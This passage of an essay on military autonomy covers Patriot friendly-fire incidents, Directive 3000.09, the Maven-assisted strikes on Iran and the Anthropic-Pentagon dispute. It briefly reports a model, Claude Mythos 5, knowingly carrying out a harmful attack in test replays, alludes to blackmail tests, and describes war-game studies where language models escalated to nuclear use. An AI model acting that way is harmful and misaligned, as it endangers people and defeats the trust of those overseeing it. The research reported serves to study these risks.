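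An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the 2 April order, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The recommended reprimand resembles the prosecution of Uber's operator, although here the officer's own misunderstood order started the launch.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots but created a new danger, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

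Hawley would keep automatic air defence, because a crew that insisted on checking each target during a mass missile attack would let some missiles through. He wants crews to learn when to trust the machine by studying hard cases, and he argues that a weapon with "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system". The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, though it judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success.

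### Meaningful human control and Directive 3000.09

Many campaigners and diplomats want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Definitions vary, but most require the decision to attack to come from someone who understands the weapon, the target and the surroundings and has enough time and power to refuse. Air defence is an obvious test of the idea because people have supervised automatic weapons there for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) draws lessons from that experience.

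Hawley is sceptical of such phrases. For about 20 years, American air-defence systems had to be under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. In his experience, developers considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

The US government uses a looser phrase. The current version of its main policy, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapon designs that leave the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. It also sets a kind of safety envelope by requiring such a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input.

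The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, made the same point about the earlier version. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and senior officials must approve them again before soldiers can use them. Defences supervised by an operator are exempt if they protect bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles seems to qualify. The condition about objects would not have saved the airmen in 2003, because the software had reported missiles.

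Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive never explains what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. The criticism is sound, but some flexibility is necessary because a single rule would have to cover both a defence with seconds to react and an air strike that officers have planned for weeks. The directive could set different minimums for each, such as how much time a reviewer must have and how recent the evidence must be.

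The policy may have changed since. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the January 2023 version was the most recent. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, the law and policy journal Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unconfirmed whether the department met it. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but does not repeat the phrase about human judgement, so it matters whether the update keeps that phrase.

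### Should weapons have more autonomy?

The most practical argument for autonomy is that it lets drones keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. Most drones depend on a continuous connection to a person, and jamming it can make them crash or drift off course. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this "tether" their critical weakness. A drone that can find its own way and recognise its target doesn't need the link, but without it, nobody can call the drone back if a bus pulls up beside the target.

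Drones also need many people. A single strike in Ukraine can take a crew of three to six, and both sides now use drones for about 80 per cent of their strike missions. Sending machines instead of people can also save lives. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members took 155 aircraft.

CSIS argues that the United States must start experimenting now because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems. But CSIS also says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. The evidence of a Russian lead is thus weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The proposal to experiment first in American exercises is sensible whether or not Russia is ahead, because mistakes there would do less harm.

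The Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge will ask Congress for new powers, but they wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing ones if Congress does not act.

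Autonomous weapons might also make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted soldiers. In its memorandum, the White House expects AI to enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians". If that proves true, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But Waymo's safety case depends on 271 million miles of driving and a known human crash rate, and weapons have no comparable public record. Weapons also face enemies who try to deceive them, which is rare for taxis. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper against rapid adoption, warns that enemies will tamper with training data and feed systems misleading inputs. It also argues that targeting software trained in one setting can be confidently wrong in another, a case of distribution shift.

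Civilian life is especially hard to capture in data. A building may have the shape and position of a barracks, but its use can change within a week if families take shelter there or a charity opens a clinic. Neighbours would know, as the villagers knew about their flood road. A soldier may not know, but can notice a row of children's bicycles outside and wonder whether civilians are inside.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign. The directive makes the people who authorise or operate a weapon answerable for using it with appropriate care and within the law of war. That works when a commander could have foreseen what the weapon would do. If the weapon attacks something that no one had reason to expect from its tests or orders, a court may find no individual at fault. Making the institution liable, as Green recommends for government algorithms, would at least give it a reason to test more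 carefully.

Automatic weapons can also trigger attacks on each other. In a third incident in 2003, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar. Each side mistook the other for an enemy while following a reasonable rule of self-defence. The two units had common commanders who could stop the exchange, but two hostile countries with automatic defences would not, and their weapons could exchange fire repeatedly before either government knew that the fighting had begun.

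### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

Maven Smart System, the software used in the war on Iran, had a different role from Patriot's. Made by the American company Palantir, it combines intelligence and helps people choose targets. CSIS notes that the Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026. If a person approves each strike, Maven does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands other weapons. Even that definition would leave out a system whose recommendations people approve without much thought.

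The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

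These explanations call for different remedies. If an old database still listed the school as a military building, officers working with paper maps could have made the same mistake, and the remedy is to check the age of the data. If someone raised a warning and nobody acted on it, the chain of command failed. If reviewers would normally have checked the building but assumed Maven had, automation bias contributed. All three could be true, because a system that presents old information neatly may make it look current.

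The public does not know which of them is right. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, nine months after the war began. It is not established what part Maven played in choosing that target, how long anyone examined it, or what the reviewer saw. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know whether Claude had any role in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

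Even without these facts, arithmetic shows what a final human decision can amount to at such a pace. A day has 1,440 minutes, so 1,000 targets leave 1.44 minutes for each if one person reviews them all. If *n* people review at the same time, and each target needs *k* of them, the time available is

1.44 × *n* / *k* minutes per target.

| Reviewers on duty at once | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
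|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 5 | 7.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 20 | 28.8 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

The number of reviewers is not public. Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, long enough to find a recent photograph, look for signs of civilians and consult a second source. A thousand checks would take 500 hours. Finishing them in one day would require about 21 trained reviewers on duty around the clock, or 63 working eight-hour shifts. A large military could provide that many if it decided to. With five on duty, each would have about seven minutes per target, enough time to do little more than read the software's summary before approving it.

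The pace of the strikes may make the time pressure on officers look greater than it was, because they can examine fixed targets long before a war starts. But an early check becomes less useful as it ages. If somebody approved a target in January and the building's use changed in February, the January check would not protect the people inside.

More time also helps only if reviewers have independent evidence to check. Reviewers who see only the outdated record that caused an error may miss the error however long they look. ARI argues that short decision times turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". This is plausible, but it does not prove what happened at Minab.

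### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is over who may limit a model's use in war. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law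 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The June memorandum is based on the same concern. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presents the memorandum as a response to the dispute.

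The government has a good reason not to let a supplier switch off a system during a battle. A contract that rules out a use in advance is different, because commanders know the limit before they plan and can buy another product. Anthropic asked for more than Directive 3000.09 requires, since the directive permits autonomous weapons after review. Anthropic's critics can fairly argue that elected governments, not companies, should set the rules for war.

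The question of who should decide is separate from whether current models are fit for the job. A developer may have evidence of its model's failures that a general lacks, such as the replays in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that an attack was harmful and carried it out anyway. A government that refuses a supplier's limits therefore still needs the supplier's test results, and must set its own limits where those results are poor.

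### Nuclear command and AI war games

Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons, where an error could do the most harm. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a political commitment with no means of inspection. It covered only that decision, so either country could still use AI to detect a launch, assess the attack or draft the options its president sees.

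Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, with a less definite result. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). If Bessent was right, the agreement is much broader than the 2024 one, but neither country has published terms it could be held to.

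American policy on this point has also become less explicit. A Biden-era framework from 2024 prohibited several uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The privacy group EPIC points out that the June memorandum rescinded the order that the framework belonged to and did not replace the framework with a similar one. This does not mean that AI now has authority over a launch. Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, and the memorandum cannot repeal that act.

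*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used war games to study how language models might behave in such a crisis. In each game, one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every leader chose among 27 kinds of action, from sending messages to launching a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated conflicts, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no developer would offer as a military adviser.

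In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is intended for the battlefield. That rate is alarming, but there is no human rate to compare it with. People also take risks in games that they would not take with real cities, and the models may have treated the crisis as a story, as Anthropic's researchers suspected in the blackmail tests.

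In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices agreed with the experts' to a considerable degree, but could be more aggressive. The models' choices also changed little when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths". A general who used such a simulation to predict how a cautious opponent would respond could be misled.

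The models in all three studies are now out of date, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave. The researchers also had the models make the decision or simulate the people making it. None of them tested how a real leader responds to a model's advice a few minutes before missiles are expected to land, although the 2024 statement would allow leaders to receive such advice.
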